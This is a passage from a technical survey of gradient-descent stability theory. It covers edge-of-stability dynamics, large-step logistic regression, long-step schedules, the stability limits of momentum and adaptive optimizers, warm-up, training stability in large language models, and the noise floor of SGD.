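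The follow-up paper *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) treats losses whose minima form a continuous set of any dimension. Gradient descent oscillates across the set and drifts along it towards lower sharpness, which is self-stabilization near a solution. Gan proves that if the step size is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at some solution, gradient descent converges to the set from every starting point close enough to that solution. The proof requires that the loss curves upward in every direction across the set, that the steepest direction is unique, that the cycle criterion holds, and that the sharpness changes along the set.

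### The largest step size that works, and chaos near it

Because squared error scores zero on the criterion, runs on the loss ½(ab − p)², with target p, don't stay in a small cycle near the original solution. Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, found the exact critical step size for this model. With s = a² + b² at the start, it is

η* = min(1/|p|, 8/(s + √(s² − 16p(ab − p)))).

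For almost every starting point, gradient descent converges to a solution if the step size η is below a critical value η*, and does not if η is above it. Near a solution where s is large, η* is about 4/s, which is twice the stability limit of that solution.

For p = 1, one run starts at (4, 0.26), next to the solution (4, 0.25). The stability limit there is about 0.125 and η* is 0.249. With a step size of 0.2, the oscillations grow until the run reaches (2.69, −1.77) at step 7. The next step lands at (0.64, 1.33), and the run then converges to about (0.73, 1.38). The sharpness at this solution is 2.4, far below the limit of 10 for this step size, whereas Gan's runs end with sharpness just below the limit.

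The outcome is much harder to predict for starting points where η is close to η*. Liang and Montúfar prove that any ball around a point on the boundary of the convergence region, however small, contains starting points that lead to solutions of very different sharpness, and others that lead to the saddle at the origin. Knowing the starting point more precisely therefore doesn't help predict the outcome.

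The boundary is smooth, but adding a penalty on the squared size of the parameters to the loss makes it a fractal. A curve describing its shape has an estimated dimension of 1.249, compared with 1 for a smooth curve and 2 for a filled area. The fractal arises because the update maps several regions of the parameter space onto the same one, so copies of each piece of the boundary appear at ever smaller scales. The same has been proved for certain starting points in matrix factorization. For deep ReLU networks, the evidence is experimental.

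### Logistic regression when the minimum is at infinity

Logistic regression fits a linear model that assigns probabilities to two classes. Let zᵢ be the feature vector of example i, multiplied by 1 or −1 depending on its class. The loss is the average of log(1 + exp(−⟨w, zᵢ⟩)) over n examples, where w holds the parameters. The data are separable if some w makes every ⟨w, zᵢ⟩ positive, which classifies all the examples correctly. Doubling such a w lowers the loss, and repeated doubling brings both the loss and its curvature toward zero, so the loss has no minimum.

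If all feature vectors have length at most 1, the curvature never exceeds 1/4, so the classical limit is 8. Suppose the two examples are (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, −0.3), and gradient descent starts at zero with a step size of 100. The loss goes through the values

0.69, 2.01, 0.30, 0.51, 0.91, 3.89, 1.42, 0.07, 0.04

and then keeps falling. The updates overshoot in the second coordinate, misclassifying one example and then the other. But every update increases the first coordinate, which helps both. After seven steps, both examples are safely on the correct side and the curvature is so small that even a step size of 100 is below the local limit. With a step size just below 8, the loss would still be above 0.45 at that point.

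*Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same interaction with the loss e⁻ˣy². Each step multiplies y by 1 − 2ηe⁻ˣ and raises x by ηe⁻ˣy². When x is small enough, y changes sign at each step and grows in magnitude. The larger y raises x faster, which lowers the curvature until y stops growing. The paper also derives rates at which the parameters of logistic regression settle down, but it verifies its assumptions only for symmetric data.

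According to *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (Gong and Li, 2026), Jingfeng Wu and colleagues proved the first general results in 2023. They showed that gradient descent converges with any constant step size η on non-degenerate separable data. The direction of w approaches the max-margin separator, the unit vector w that makes the smallest ⟨w, zᵢ⟩ as large as possible. This largest value is the margin γ. The constants in their bounds grew exponentially with η.

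In 2024, Wu and colleagues removed the exponential dependence. They divided the run into an unstable phase, in which the loss may rise, and a stable phase, in which it always falls. Once the loss drops below 1/η, the run is in the stable phase. They proved that the length of the unstable phase is at most proportional to η, and that after t further steps the loss is about 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors. For a run of T steps, choosing η proportional to T gives a final loss of about 1/T², compared with 1/T for step sizes below the limit.

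In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used step sizes that increase as the loss falls. Their method reaches an arbitrarily small loss after about 1/γ² steps, and no method that uses only full-batch gradients can improve on this in the worst case.

For constant step sizes, it remained unclear whether the unstable phase really lengthens in proportion to η. Crawshaw and Liu (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent*, proved that with two features it doesn't lengthen beyond a certain η, and they conjectured the same for any number of features. Wen, Wen and Teng (October 2026) disproved the conjecture in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*. With three or more examples and features, the unstable phase's worst-case length grows as a power of log η. Gong and Li found a bound of the same kind by a different method.

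Musat and Boumal (2026), in *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps*, nevertheless proved that for any given dataset, a large enough η reaches any accuracy within a fixed number of steps. This is compatible with the result of Wen and colleagues because they choose a new, harder dataset for each η, while Musat and Boumal fix the dataset and then raise η. The required η depends on details of the data beyond n and γ. The table compares the guarantees for constant step sizes, where n is the number of examples, d the number of features and ε the target loss.

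| Result | Setting | Unstable phase | Steps to reach loss ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | any d | at most proportional to η | about 1/√ε |
| Crawshaw and Liu | d = 2, large η | independent of η | independent of ε |
| Gong and Li | any d, large η | at most (log η)ᵖ, where p depends on γ and the rank of the data | (log 1/ε)ᵖ |
| Wen and colleagues | n and d at least 3, large η | (log η)ᵏ in the worst case, where k = min(n, d) − 2 | (log 1/ε)ᵏ |
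| Musat and Boumal | one fixed dataset, η above a threshold set by the data | at most 4n/γ² + 1 | at most 4n/γ² + 1 |

Wen and colleagues explain where the logarithms come from. An example that the model already classifies well contributes almost nothing to the gradient, but updates driven by other examples can slowly reduce its margin until it significantly affects the gradient again. Each additional example and dimension allows one more level of such reversals. With a thousand examples and features, k is 998, and (log η)⁹⁹⁸ is larger than η for any practical step size, so the older linear bound is more useful for data of that size.

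In Musat and Boumal's proof, dividing w by η and letting η go to infinity turns gradient descent into a version of the perceptron, a classification algorithm from the 1950s that corrects w using only misclassified examples. The perceptron stops once it classifies every example correctly, which takes at most about 4n/γ² steps. Gradient descent with a large η follows almost the same path, but with parameters η times as large, so its final loss is exponentially small in η.

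This makes "any accuracy" less impressive than it sounds. With a single example z = 1, one step from zero gives w = η/2. For η = 100, the loss is then about 2 × 10⁻²² because w is long, but the classifier makes the same decisions as with η = 1.

### Logistic regression on data that are not separable

If no w classifies every example correctly, and the features vary in every direction, the loss has a unique finite minimum and large steps no longer have an advantage. The simplest case has one feature, always equal to 1, and half the examples in each class. The loss is then log cosh(w/2) plus a constant, which is the function from the opening example stretched horizontally by a factor of 2. The stability limit is 8, and with a step size of 8.8, gradient descent can settle into a cycle between w ≈ 1.1 and w ≈ −1.1.

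Even a step size below the local limit of 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the minimum, may not guarantee convergence to the minimum. In *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024) prove that with one parameter, gradient descent converges from any starting point if the step size is below 1/λ. But for every step size between 1/λ and 2/λ, they construct a dataset on which some runs converge to a stable cycle instead. With more parameters, runs can converge to a cycle even at step sizes below 1/λ.

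This is consistent with the guarantee for step sizes below 2/L, because L bounds the curvature everywhere and can be far larger than λ. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) explains the role of outliers in these constructions. An outlier with a very long feature vector can contribute almost no gradient or curvature at the minimum, where the model classifies it correctly with great confidence. If a step makes the model misclassify the outlier, its gradient becomes very large and pushes the weights back, and this can repeat forever.

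Neural networks that fit their data can behave more like the separable case, because their logistic loss also has no minimum at finite weights. But *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* notes that earlier analyses of two-layer networks trained with large steps from initialization all assume that a linear model can separate the data.

### Long steps that pay off in combination

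So far the step size has been constant, and a constant step above 2/L fails on the parabola with curvature L. But an occasional long step can help if short steps before or after it offset the error growth it causes. For quadratic losses with curvatures between 1 and 20, 2/L is 0.1. The table shows the factors by which two steps multiply the error in the steepest and shallowest directions.

| Step size | Factor, curvature 20 | Factor, curvature 1 |
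|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | −0.16 | 0.94 |
| 0.264 | −4.29 | 0.74 |
| both together | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The short step cuts the error in the steepest direction to 16% of its initial value, and the long step then more than quadruples what remains. Together they multiply the error by at most 0.69 in every direction, compared with 0.82 for two steps of the best constant size, 2/21. If 20 and 1 were the only curvatures, steps of 1/20 and 1 would reach the minimum exactly, but steps of 0.058 and 0.264 also reduce the error for every curvature in between.

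These step sizes come from Chebyshev polynomials. After n steps on a quadratic, the error along a direction with curvature λ has been multiplied by a polynomial in λ, and these step sizes minimize that polynomial's largest absolute value over the range of curvatures. David Young published this method in 1953. For a condition number κ of 1,000, it cuts the error to a thousandth in about 120 steps, compared with about 3,450 for the best constant step size. In general, the number of steps grows with √κ instead of κ.

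On other losses, the Hessian can change between the short step and the long one, so the short step may have reduced the error in the wrong direction. For convex L-smooth losses, Ye and Liu (2026) note in *Silver Rate Is (Almost) Optimal for Gradient Descent* that no constant step size can do better than an error proportional to 1/n after n steps. Constant step sizes are limited by the two worst cases in Kim's bound, slow progress on gentle slopes and overshooting on a parabola, and a good schedule has to handle both.

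Jason Altschuler and Pablo Parrilo's silver schedule does this by placing a longer step between two copies of a shorter schedule. In units of 1/L, its first seven steps for convex losses are

1.41, 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41, 2, 1.41.

On the parabola with curvature L, the step of 3.41 multiplies the error by −2.41, but each step of 1.41 multiplies it by −0.41, and all seven steps together reduce the error to 7% of its initial size. On a straight slope, the seven steps move as far as 13 steps of size 1/L. Each time the schedule doubles in length, the sum of its steps grows by a factor close to 1 + √2, the silver ratio, which gives the schedule its name. The sum of n steps is therefore roughly proportional to nᵖ, where p = log₂(1 + √2) ≈ 1.27.

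Altschuler and Parrilo proved that the gap between the loss and its minimum after n steps falls as 1/n^1.27 for every convex L-smooth loss that has a minimum. Ignoring constants, this improves on 1/n by a factor of about n^0.27, which is only 6.5 after 1,000 steps. If the loss is also strongly convex, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows with κ^0.79 instead of κ. The loss can rise at individual steps, so neither the descent lemma nor a single-step contraction argument could prove these results.

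They conjectured that no other schedule achieves a better rate, and three papers have since settled the question. In September 2026, Ye and Liu proved that the rate is optimal among schedules with no negative steps, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of n. A paper by He and Cheng extended this result to schedules with negative steps. In November, Jeong and Hong removed the extra factor in *Silver rate is sharp for gradient descent* (2026), so no schedule can improve on the silver schedule by more than a constant factor. They also proved the matching result for strongly convex losses.

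Their proof limits how many long steps a schedule can contain. If a schedule of n steps brings the run closer to the minimum on every strongly convex loss with a given L and κ, then for any A up to κ, at most a constant times n/A^0.79 of the steps can be longer than A/L. If a schedule has more long steps than that, one can construct a loss on which the overshooting outweighs the progress.

These rates assume that the number of steps is known in advance. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues constructed a single endless schedule that gives a good result whenever training stops, but its exponent is only about 1.12. Ye and Liu proved that no such schedule without negative steps has a better exponent. Both lower bounds apply only to step sizes fixed before training, so they don't rule out faster rates for methods that set each step size using gradients computed during training.

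## How do momentum, adaptive optimizers and warm-up change the limit?

Classical momentum raises the stability limit, while Nesterov's variant lowers it. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale each parameter, so their limit applies to the rescaled curvature. All these limits are exact on quadratic losses. On other convex losses, the momentum settings best for quadratics can make training cycle forever or diverge. In one large comparison on a small neural network, the curvature stayed within a factor of three of the predicted limit for every optimizer except AdaGrad. The theory explains warm-up well, but only partly explains other practices in training large models.

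### The limits on a quadratic

Boris Polyak's heavy-ball method, published in 1964, adds a fraction β of the previous step to each gradient step:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − η∇f(xₖ) + β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

On a parabola with curvature λ and its minimum at 0, the gradient is λxₖ. Substituting xₖ = zᵏ gives the characteristic equation

z² − (1 + β − ηλ)z + β = 0.

Every run is a combination of powers of the two roots, so it converges if both roots are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The product of the roots is β, so if they are complex, both have absolute value √β, which is below 1. A run can therefore become unstable only through a real root that reaches 1 or −1. At z = 1 the left side equals ηλ, which is never zero for a positive step size. At z = −1 it equals 2 + 2β − ηλ. The method therefore converges for 0 < ηλ < 2 + 2β. *Provable non-accelerations of the heavy-ball method* (Goujaud, Taylor and Dieuleveut,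 2023) gives the same condition.

At the limit, the parameter alternates between x and −x. After a step from −x to x, momentum moves it a further 2βx in the same direction. The gradient step has to cancel this movement and also cover the distance 2x back to −x, so the oscillation needs a larger ηλ to continue than it would without momentum.

Nesterov's method first moves ahead by β(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) and then takes a gradient step from there. At the stability limit, the iterates alternate between x and −x. The point ahead of x is then (1 + 2β)x, where the gradient is 1 + 2β times as large as at x. The next value is (1 + 2β)(1 − ηλ)x, and setting it equal to −x gives the limit ηλ = (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β).

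Many implementations use a running average of the gradients, m′ = βm + (1 − β)g, and subtract ηm′. This is heavy ball with η(1 − β) in place of η, so the limit becomes 2(1 + β)/(1 − β). For a fair comparison, the last column of the table measures the step by its total effect under a steady gradient, which is η/(1 − β) for the first two momentum methods.

| Method | Limit on ηλ | Limit at β = 0.9 | Limit at β = 0.9, same units |
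|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Heavy ball | 2 + 2β | 3.8 | 38 |
| Nesterov | (2 + 2β)/(1 + 2β) | 1.36 | 13.6 |
| Heavy ball with running average | 2(1 + β)/(1 − β) | 38 | 38 |

With β = 0.9, heavy-ball momentum accumulates a steady gradient to 10 times its size but shrinks one that changes sign at every step to 0.53 times its size. It therefore moves much faster in shallow directions and damps oscillation in steep ones.

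### Early growth

For a quadratic with curvatures between μ and L, Polyak's best settings are

η = 4/(√L + √μ)² and β = q², with q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1).

The spectral radius of the update is then q, compared with (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) for gradient descent with its best step size. The product ηL is κ/(κ + 1) times the stability limit, the same fraction as for gradient descent with its best step size.

A spectral radius below 1 guarantees only eventual decay. With Polyak's settings, the two roots in the steepest direction coincide at −q, and zᵏ is then joined by a second solution, kzᵏ. If the run starts at rest with an error of 1 in this direction, the size of the error after k steps is

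(1 + (1 + q)k)qᵏ.

For κ = 1,000, q is about 0.939. The error grows to 11.6 by step 15, which raises this direction's contribution to the loss about 135-fold, and then starts to fall. It reaches a thousandth of its initial value after 204 steps, compared with about 3,450 for gradient descent.

### Heavy ball can cycle forever

Lessard, Recht and Packard (2016), in *Analysis and Design of Optimization Algorithms via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, constructed a strongly convex loss with one parameter on which these settings fail. Its curvature is 25 everywhere except between 1 and 2, where it is 1. The condition number is 25, so η is 1/9 and β is 4/9, and ηL is 2.78, below the limit of 2.89. Yet a run that starts at rest at 3.3 settles into the cycle

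0.65, −1.80, 2.12, 0.65, …

and never approaches the minimum at 0.

Dividing the gradient at each point of the cycle by the parameter gives 25, 25 and 13.7, so the run moves as it would on a parabola whose curvature took these values in turn. For each curvature alone, the update matrix has a spectral radius of 2/3, but the product of the three matrices has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 because it returns the run to where it started. This is possible because the heavy-ball matrices shrink different norms, so their product need not shrink any norm. Gradient descent cannot fail in this way because its update matrices are symmetric. Below the limit, they all shrink Euclidean distance, and so does their product.

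The cycle also attracts nearby runs. A small deviation from it can double at first, but Lessard and colleagues show that eight steps together form a contraction, so the deviation shrinks toward zero.

They suspected a counterexample because their numerical method could prove convergence only for condition numbers κ up to about 18. Badithela and Seiler later found the exact threshold, 9 + 4√5 (about 17.9). *Two Answers on Heavy-Ball Dynamics* (Pasechnyuk-Vilensky and Takáč, 2026) proves that Polyak's settings converge on every smooth strongly convex loss below this threshold, and that some runs diverge exponentially above it. For κ = 25, their three-parameter construction grows by about 8% per step. As κ increases, the worst-case growth approaches 71% per step.

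Other settings are safer, but they give up most of the speed. Goujaud and colleagues proved that for every constant η and β, heavy ball either needs a number of steps proportional to κ on some quadratic, or cycles on some other loss in the class. In their cycles, the parameters visit the corners of a regular polygon, which requires at least two parameters. Fotopoulos, Helcig and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Acceleration of the Heavy-Ball Method in 1D*, extended the result to losses with one parameter. They rotate the polygon by a chosen angle, project it onto a line, and show that heavy ball follows the projected cycle on some smooth strongly convex loss.

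Hernanz (2026), in *The Optimal Rate Constant of Heavy-Ball Momentum on Smooth Strongly Convex Functions*, found that for large κ, the best guaranteed factor per step for heavy ball is about 1 − 8/κ. The factor for gradient descent is 1 − 2/κ, so the best heavy ball is four times faster. Polyak's settings achieve about 1 − 2/√κ on quadratics. For κ = 10,000, Hernanz's settings have nearly the same momentum as Polyak's, 0.96, but a step size of 0.30/L instead of 3.92/L.

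The lower bound comes from runs that spiral slowly towards the minimum. Along such a spiral, the gradient is the position vector rotated by a fixed angle and rescaled. A quadratic loss cannot produce this gradient because its Hessian is symmetric, but a non-quadratic convex loss can, though only with a reduced range of curvature. Hernanz shows that a spiral with factor 1 − c/κ is possible if some number w satisfies c(2w − 1) ≥ 8w², which requires c ≥ 8.

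These slow spirals occur only when the loss has no second derivative at the minimum. If the loss is twice continuously differentiable there, any run that gets close enough converges at the fast rate for quadratics, but a run may cycle without ever getting that close. Goujaud and colleagues show that cycling persists under small changes to the starting point, the settings and the gradients, and that additional smoothness assumptions do not restore the guarantee of the fast rate.

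### Nesterov's method and the convergence of its iterates

Nesterov's method has a lower stability limit than heavy ball, but it converges quickly on every smooth strongly convex loss. With a step size of 1/L and β = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), it multiplies the distance to the minimum by about √(1 − 1/√κ) per step, up to a constant factor. For κ = 1,000, a thousandfold reduction takes about 430 steps, plus some extra steps to offset the constant.

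Nesterov's look-ahead gradient damps steep directions more than shallow ones. In a direction with curvature λ, the two roots of its characteristic equation have the product β(1 − ηλ), compared with β in every direction under heavy ball. With η = 1/L, both of Nesterov's roots are zero in a direction with curvature L.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, Nesterov's method uses momentum that approaches 1, and the gap between the loss and its minimum falls as 1/k² after k steps. *A Lower Bound for the Heavy-Ball Method on Smooth Convex Functions* (2026) rules out this guarantee for heavy ball, even if its step sizes and momentum vary on a schedule fixed in advance.

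The parameters may not converge even when the loss falls, because a convex loss can have many minima and a run might keep drifting among them. The known bound on the length of Nesterov's kth step is proportional to 1/k, which doesn't rule out such drifting because steps of that size can add up to an infinite distance. Antonin Chambolle and Charles Dossal had already proved convergence for slightly weaker momentum when, in October 2025, two papers proved it for Nesterov's original choice: *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, whose proof was found with the help of AI, and *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes*.

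The core of the argument is short. Let tₖ be the sequence that sets the momentum, which grows roughly as k/2, and define

zₖ = xₖ₋₁ + tₖ(xₖ − xₖ₋₁).

For any minimum x*, the standard analysis uses an energy that never increases:

Eₖ(x*) = ηtₖ²(f(xₖ) − f*) + ½‖zₖ − x*‖².

This keeps zₖ bounded. Each xₖ is a weighted average of xₖ₋₁ and zₖ, so the iterates xₖ stay bounded too. Since the loss approaches its lowest value, every limit point of the iterates (a point that some subsequence approaches) is a minimizer.

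Suppose u and v are both limit points of xₖ. The energies Eₖ(u) and Eₖ(v) both converge, so their difference does too. In that difference, the loss terms and the ‖zₖ‖² terms cancel, leaving ⟨zₖ, v − u⟩ plus a constant. The inner product ⟨zₖ, v − u⟩ therefore converges, and by averaging, ⟨xₖ, v − u⟩ converges to the same number. Since one subsequence of xₖ converges to u and another to v, that number must equal both ⟨u, v − u⟩ and ⟨v, v − u⟩. These are equal only if ‖v − u‖² = 0, so u = v and the whole sequence converges to this point.

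### Adaptive optimizers rescale the curvature

Adam and its variant AdamW are the standard optimizers for language models. Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. RMSProp has no momentum, so it divides the current gradient instead of an average. AdaGrad divides the current gradient by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients.

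Put these divisors on the diagonal of a matrix P, called the preconditioner. The update without momentum is x′ = x − ηP⁻¹∇f(x). If P stays fixed, changing the coordinates to y = P^½x turns this into plain gradient descent on a loss with the Hessian

P^−½HP^−½.

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the preconditioned sharpness, replaces the ordinary sharpness. With momentum, the limits from the table apply to it, so for Adam with β = 0.9 it must stay below 38/η.

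For example, the loss ½(20x² + y²) has curvatures 20 and 1. If the divisors are 10 for x and 1 for y, the preconditioned curvatures are 2 and 1, and the step-size limit without momentum rises from 0.1 to 1. The rescaling works one parameter at a time, so it helps less if the steep direction is not aligned with a parameter axis. If we rotate this loss by 45 degrees and both parameters have the same divisor, the condition number is still 20.

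An adaptive optimizer's divisors shrink along with the gradients, which can increase the preconditioned curvature as training proceeds. For one parameter x with curvature λ and an optimizer that divides each gradient by its own absolute value, the preconditioned curvature is λ/(λ|x|) = 1/|x|, which reaches the limit of 2/η when |x| = η/2. Every step has length η, so at that distance the run jumps between η/2 and −η/2 forever. It can get closer to the minimum only if the step size falls, which is one reason to lower it towards the end of training.

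### How close do networks stay to the predicted limits?

In *The Road Taken*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested such predictions on 14 optimizer configurations, each with five step sizes. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 200 tanh units on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with full-batch gradients.

Their general formula covers any optimizer that adds up past gradients with fixed weights Q₀, Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and then applies a preconditioner. With Q(z) = Q₀ + Q₁/z + Q₂/z² + …, the characteristic equation in a direction with preconditioned curvature λ is

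z − 1 + ηλQ(z) = 0.

At ηλ = 0, one root lies at 1 and all the others lie inside the unit circle. The root at 1 moves inwards as ηλ grows. Roots move continuously, so the method becomes unstable only when one of them reaches the circle again. A root can lie at the point z = e^(iω) of the circle only if

ηλ = (1 − e^(iω))/Q(e^(iω)),

and the smallest positive real value of this expression is the limit. Lee and Lee call it 2/Γ, so that the condition reads ηSΓ < 2, where S is the preconditioned sharpness. For the momentum methods above, the root reaches the circle at −1, and Γ is simply Q(−1).

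The formula also covers optimizers for which this shortcut fails. If an optimizer averages the gradients twice in succession, with momentum values of 0.7 and 0.85, the shortcut gives a limit of about 140. The true limit is 0.68, lower than for gradient descent without averaging. The double average lags so far behind the gradient that it keeps pushing the parameter past the minimum, and the parameter swings back and forth about once every 23 steps. Tests on a parabola confirmed the 0.68 limit to within half a percent.

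For the neural network, Lee and Lee divided the measured S by its predicted limit. For each run, they took the median of this ratio from the first time it exceeded 0.75 to the last time it dropped below 0.75. Three of the 70 runs never reached 0.75. The table shows how the median varied with step size for some of the optimizers.

| Optimizer | Predicted limit on ηS | Measured S divided by its limit |
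|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 | 0.904 to 1.624 |
| Heavy ball | 3.8 | 0.820 to 0.964 |
| Nesterov | 1.36 | 0.836 to 1.123 |
| Adam | 38 | 0.927 to 0.980 |
| AMSGrad, a variant of Adam | 38 | 0.789 to 0.979 |
| RMSProp | 2 | 1.349 to 1.646 |
| Two averages, 0.4 and 0.7 | 2.57 | 0.982 to 2.646 |
| AdaGrad | 2 | 1.424 to 21.07 |

The prediction works well for Adam and heavy ball, whose limits differ by a factor of ten. For plain gradient descent, the five medians rose as the step size increased from 0.02 to 0.2, with values of 0.904, 1.130, 1.246, 1.478 and 1.624. Plain gradient descent has neither momentum nor a preconditioner, so errors in modelling them cannot explain the excess. The AdaGrad figure of 21.07 deserves less weight because Lee and Lee's summary for AdaGrad uses only 3 of 350 measurements. They mark both the AdaGrad and RMSProp results as sparse.

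They attribute the excess to the direction of the updates. The limit assumes that the optimizer moves along the steepest direction, but an actual update u also has components in flatter ones. The change in the loss over one step is exactly

−η⟨g, u⟩ + ½η²⟨u, H̄u⟩,

where g is the gradient and H̄ is a weighted average of the Hessians along the step. Lee and Lee propose the ratio of the second term to the first, without signs, as the realized edge of stability. It equals 1 when the two terms cancel and the loss stays the same. In the summary figures for gradient descent, the sharpness is 1.124 times its limit but the realized ratio is 0.983, and for the extreme AdaGrad run it is about 1.00. The ratio needs no measurement of the sharpness, which cuts the computing time of the measurement by 95% in their test.

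This explains how a step can lower the loss when the sharpness is above its limit. It does not predict how far above the limit a run will settle, because that also depends on the direction of the updates, which has to be measured. The explanation still needs self-stabilization, because on a quadratic even a tiny component along a direction with curvature above the limit would keep growing. For plain gradient descent, the realized ratio is η/2 times the average curvature in Litman's identity, so it has to average close to 1 in long runs at the edge. Across all optimizers, the reported values range from about 0 to 1.01, so a ratio of about 1 behaves more like a ceiling than a level at which every run settles.

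### Warm-up

Warm-up means starting with a very small step size and raising it to its target over the first part of training. If the sharpness is high at the start, the full step size may be far above the limit. A small excess can correct itself, as in the earlier example L(x, s) = ½sx² − 0.02s, where s is the curvature in the x direction. At the starting point x = 0.5, s = 10, the limit on the step size is 0.2. With a step size of 0.25, x reaches 3.8 and the curvature drops to 4.1 within nine steps, which raises the limit to 0.49. With a step size of 1, x jumps to −4.5 and then to 40, the curvature turns negative, and the run diverges.

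Warm-up keeps the excess small while the parameters move to flatter regions. Justin Gilmer and colleagues reported in 2022 that successful training runs on a range of classification tasks either avoid regions of high curvature early on or leave them, and that warm-up helps them do so. The sharpness can also fall without overshooting. In Lee and Lee's sweep over ten optimizers, the runs with the smallest step sizes ended with a lower sharpness than they started with. This happened in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer.

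Warm-up also helps Adam because its first step moves every parameter by almost exactly η, however small that parameter's gradient. This happens because the average gradient and the root of the average squared gradient have the same size at that step. The theory explains why warm-up helps but not how long it should last, so practitioners choose its length by experiment.

### Large language models

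Measuring the sharpness directly takes a lot of computation for models with billions of parameters, so in 2026 Dayal Kalra and colleagues proposed a measure that needs fewer than ten evaluations of the loss. They take the optimizer's next update, find the smallest step size at which it would raise the loss, and divide 2 by that step size. In language models with up to 7 billion parameters, they observed both progressive sharpening and the edge of stability. Like Lee and Lee's ratio, their measure describes curvature along the update, which can be much lower than the sharpness.

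Loss spikes have several causes, and the stability limit covers only some of them. One cause specific to Adam is that its divisors adapt slowly. Suppose a parameter's gradient has long been 1 and suddenly becomes 100. With the usual averaging constants of 0.9 for the gradient and 0.999 for its square, the average gradient rises to 10.9 but the divisor only to 3.3, so the parameter moves 3.3 times as far as usual. With 0.95 for the square, a common choice for language models, the divisor rises to 22.4 and the parameter moves only half as far as usual. This calculation supports using a constant lower than 0.999, but it does not show that 0.95 is the best value.

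Other remedies limit particular quantities inside the network. When training its 2025 large language model Kimi K2, Moonshot AI shrank the query and key weights of an attention layer whenever the layer's scores became too large, and it reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion training tokens. The scores depend on products of these weights, much like the prediction ab in the earlier model, where larger weights mean higher curvature. Shrinking the weights may well limit curvature too, but Moonshot chose the threshold empirically, and a run without spikes does not show which mechanism prevented them.

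Developers also need to choose step sizes for models too large to tune directly, and theory helps by showing how the limit depends on width. The earlier model with N pairs of parameters divides its prediction by √N. Without this division, its sharpness at a solution would be the sum of all aᵢ² + bᵢ² instead of their average, so if the weights stayed the same size as N grew, the largest stable step size for gradient descent would fall as 1/N. Adam needs a different rule. If each of the N weights leading into a unit moves by η, and all the moves push the unit's input in the same direction, the input changes in proportion to Nη, so η must fall as 1/N to keep the change the same.

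Greg Yang and colleagues developed the maximal update parametrization, which sets each layer's initial weights and step sizes according to its width. In 2022 they tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and transferred its settings to one with 6.7 billion. Keeping updates stable at every width does not imply that the best step size stays the same. In 2025 Soufiane Hayou proved that, for networks without nonlinear activations, the best step size under this parametrization approaches a nonzero constant as width grows. For transformers, the evidence that the best step size transfers across widths is still experimental.

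## What changes when each gradient is computed from a random batch?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates each gradient from a small random batch of training examples. With a constant step size η, the parameters usually keep moving around a minimum instead of converging to it, and only their probability distribution converges. There is also more than one step-size limit, because most runs can converge while rare ones move extremely far from the minimum. In neural networks trained with small batches, the ordinary sharpness settles below 2/η. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that the curvature of each batch's loss along its own gradient settles near 2/η instead.

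### The noise floor

The model in the opening section predicts a single number x for the examples 1 and 3. If each step uses one example drawn at random, the gradient is x − 1 or x − 3, which is the full gradient x − 2 plus noise of 1 or −1. More generally, on a parabola with curvature a and minimum x*, noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ² gives

x′ − x* = (1 − ηa)(x − x*) − ηξ.

The noise averages out, so the mean error shrinks by the factor 1 − ηa per step, as it does with full batches. The variance V of the error behaves differently. Each step shrinks the old variance but adds some new variance:

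V′ = (1 − ηa)²V + η²σ².

The two effects balance at V = ησ²/(a(2 − ηa)), which is the noise floor. In the example, both a and σ² equal 1.

| Step size | Steps to cut the mean error to a thousandth | Final variance | Typical distance from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 0.0526 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 688 | 0.0050 | 0.07 |

Making the step size ten times smaller brings the parameter only about three times closer to the minimum, and getting there takes ten times as many steps.

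### What two runs have in common

Suppose two runs start at 10 and −6 with a step size of 0.5, and both draw the examples 1, 3 and 3. The first goes through 5.5, 4.25 and 3.625, and the second through −2.5, 0.25 and 1.625. The gap between them halves at every step, from 16 to 8, 4 and 2, because both runs have the same noise, which cancels in the difference. Neither run converges to a single point, but after a while the starting point no longer matters. Here the position ends up uniformly distributed between 1 and 3.

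Dieuleveut, Durmus and Bach (2017), in *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains*, use this coupling argument for any μ-strongly convex loss whose individual examples have convex, L-smooth losses. Take two runs that use the same examples and expand the squared distance between them after one step. In the cross term, the random gradients average to the full gradients. The smoothness of each example's loss bounds the squared term, and strong convexity bounds what is left. On average, each step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most

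1 − 2μη(1 − ηL/2),

which is below 1 for step sizes between 0 and 2/L. The same factor appeared earlier for the loss under the PL inequality.

This makes SGD a contraction on probability distributions. The distance between two distributions is the Wasserstein distance of order 2, which is the smallest root-mean-square gap achievable by pairing their draws. Distributions with finite variance form a complete space under this distance, so by Banach's theorem SGD has a unique fixed point. This fixed point is a stationary distribution, meaning that another step of SGD leaves it unchanged.

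### Shrinking steps and averaging

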